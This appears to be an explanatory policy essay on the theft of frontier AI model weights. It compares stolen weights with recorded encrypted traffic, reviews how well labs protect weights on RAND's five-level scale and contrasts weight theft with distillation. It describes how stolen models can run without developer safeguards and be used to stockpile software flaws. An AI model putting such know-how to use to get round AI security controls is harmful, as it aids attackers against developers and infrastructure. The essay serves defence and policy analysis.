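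Doubling the pace may not be realistic, because Glasswing's backlog is partly due to a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, and raising the alarm would not quickly add more. Owners can take some temporary measures faster. CBS News reports that the NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems with vulnerable cryptography that "cannot be remediated immediately". The same measures could protect a water plant while it waits for a software fix, although disconnecting equipment may make the plant harder to run.

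Detecting the theft can also change who should have access to the model. Restricting it to selected defenders keeps it from attackers, but once a hostile state has a copy, the restriction no longer works against that state. The developer might then reasonably give more hospitals and utilities access so that they can catch up on their defences, though it would still have to consider the risk that criminals gain access through one of the new users.

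The difference between stealing access and stealing weights matters most at this point. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched Glasswing. A developer can shut off such access once it discovers the breach, but it cannot shut off a copy of the weights running on somebody else's computers.

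### How far the comparison with recorded traffic holds

Someone who steals usable weights can use them without waiting for Q-day. They need only enough computing power to run the model, which is far less than it took to train. They can also run it without the safeguards its developer applies to customers, as Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* points out.

Another difference is that a stolen model loses its advantage as rivals catch up, whereas a stolen medical record stays sensitive however good computers become. In the example, the stolen weights put the thief ahead of other attackers for five months. After that, others have the capability too. The weights can still save the thief the cost of training a similar model, but that saving also shrinks quickly.

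During those five months, however, a stolen model can do far more damage than a broken session key, which usually decrypts only one recorded session. A thief can run many copies of the model at once and use them against any software the model can examine. The number of chips the thief has limits how much work the copies can do, but the thief does not need to steal the model again for each target.

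The comparison holds best for what happens after the theft. A developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and improving security afterwards protects only later models. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made their own copies. That leak was obvious because it was public. A state that wanted to keep its advantage would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, as it would a cable tap.

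### Flaws found now and kept for later

The closest counterpart to an archive of recorded traffic is a store of software flaws. A thief can use a stolen model to find flaws, keep some of them secret and exploit them years later, possibly after the model itself is out of date. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, warns that stolen models could help Chinese hackers find previously unknown flaws, but it does not discuss storing them, so the comparison with an archive is an inference.

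In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 secret flaws and found that they stayed usable for nearly seven years on average. Outsiders publicly disclosed only about 6% of a given stock in a year. At that rate, disclosure would take about 12 years to remove half the stock.

Defenders can make the stored flaws useless by finding and repairing them, but they have no similar remedy for recorded traffic. If they have the same model as the thief, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Suppose this lets them remove half of the thief's stock each year instead of 6%. A stock of 1,000 flaws would then shrink to about 31 in five years. The remaining flaws would probably be mostly in old equipment and neglected software, where owners are slowest to install fixes.

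The halving rate is an assumption, and it holds only if defenders keep searching after the lead ends. It also covers only unexploited flaws. If the thief breaks into a system before the owner repairs it, the repair may not remove the intruder. Owners who learn of a theft should therefore check for earlier break-ins as well as install the missing fixes.

A developer's list of unrepaired flaws needs strong protection for the same reason. Anthropic has reported thousands of flaws that maintainers have not yet fixed, and a thief who stole the details would not need to run a model to find them.

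### How well AI companies protect their weights

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND published the scale that most discussions of weight security now use. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company that one of the co-authors leads.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
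|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The leading companies appear to be near the middle of the scale. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a *Financial Times* report of December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. Reuters could not verify the report. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully" at level 3.

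Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal. This is good evidence because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the level required. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them, according to Newsit, but that does not establish whether those layers would stop a determined state.

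None of this is evidence that a state has stolen a leading model. Two well-known incidents involved other material. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned details of the company's designs, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Both are consistent with the view of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that knowledge is harder to contain than weights. The press did not report the OpenAI breach until more than a year after it happened, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that nothing has been stolen since.

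Reaching level 5 could take much longer than any plausible lead. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that it would take up to five years of research and development, at a time when most laboratories were at level 2 or 3. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for level 5 buildings in which a model could answer requests while its weights stayed protected. The design separates the system into sealed parts and uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Developers would have to finish building such a facility before they trained the model it was meant to protect.

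Rosen says stronger security could also slow research, because it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. This conflict is worse for training methods, because so much of a company's daily work involves them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest security levels for methods to include measures such as isolated offices, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. They suggest that a company could sensibly choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

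Competition gives each company a reason to postpone this work. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven sets of US security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four ways to govern AI developers. They rated standards enforced by government highest for security and self-regulation lowest, with federal purchasing rules and an industry certificate in between. They also rated enforced standards the heaviest burden on companies, followed by purchasing rules, with certification and self-regulation tied as the lightest. These ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews, since no government has yet tried the options on AI developers. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also thinks governments should require companies to do more.

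AI companies have begun to recruit people who know how states steal secrets. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. These recruits may help a company spot a spy or a suspicious supplier, but they cannot make up for a data centre that was not built to resist attacks by a state.

### Copying a model through its answers

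A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In a method called distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

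| | Theft of weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The model itself | Another model with some of its abilities |
| What the copier must do next | Find enough chips to run it | Train a model on the answers |
| The developer's safeguards | No longer apply | Limit which answers the copier can collect |
| If the developer notices early | It may be too late | It can close the accounts and stop further copying |

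Distillation needs access to the original model's answers, so a model that only selected defenders can use is harder to distil than a public one. The main effect of distillation is probably to make equivalent models spread sooner. If it moved that date from month 8 to month 6 in the example, every attacker would gain two months. Stealing the weights would give the thief five months, and other attackers would gain nothing unless the thief shared the weights.

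The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese companies could use stolen American models to train smaller, cheaper ones, which would get around some limits on their access to advanced chips. If they released those smaller models, the theft would also give everyone the capability sooner.

US policy has started to deal with distillation, sometimes under the name of model theft. *Scaling Securely*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, treats a White House memorandum and a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 as responses to distillation, and recommends going further. Measures against distillation, such as finding and closing suspicious accounts, would do little to stop someone from copying the weights out of a data centre.

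### Theft by one state or release to everyone

Theft by one state arguably matters less than wide release. A capable state already has skilled hackers and may have a similar model of its own. It also risks retaliation if it causes serious damage, a risk that may not deter a criminal group nobody can identify. And it has a reason to keep the weights to itself, because sharing them would give away its advantage. One secret theft would therefore leave most of society with the adaptation buffer Toner describes.

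For a rough comparison, suppose that in the example 20 other groups would use the model for attacks once equivalents spread at month 8. Without a theft, defenders face four months of exposure to each group, or 80 group-months in total. The theft at month 2 adds five months of exposure to one attacker. That attacker would have to do 16 times as much damage per month as an average group for the theft to add as much harm as the spread of equivalents.

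A state might well do that much damage. It can run many copies of the model at once, employ people to check the findings, and choose the systems whose loss would hurt most. It can also use its five months to quietly steal secrets or get into networks it may want to disrupt later, so fear of retaliation may not restrain it much. The same weights could help its researchers build the next model, which would shorten the lead that model gives defenders.

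The stronger reply is that the capability may spread beyond the state that stole it. The thief could sell the weights, lose them to another thief or publish a model trained on them. If the capability reached all 20 groups at month 5 instead of month 8, it would add 60 group-months of exposure, 12 times what the first thief gained directly. On these numbers, and counting every attacker equally, a chance of early spread of only about 8% would add as much expected exposure as the thief's own use of the model. Nobody has good evidence for the actual chance.

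How much an organisation should worry about model theft probably depends on who would want to attack it. A defence ministry or an electric grid is an obvious target for a state and could face attacks months before any wide release. A regional hospital is more likely to be attacked by criminals who want a ransom, so its main danger is that a stolen model spreads to them.
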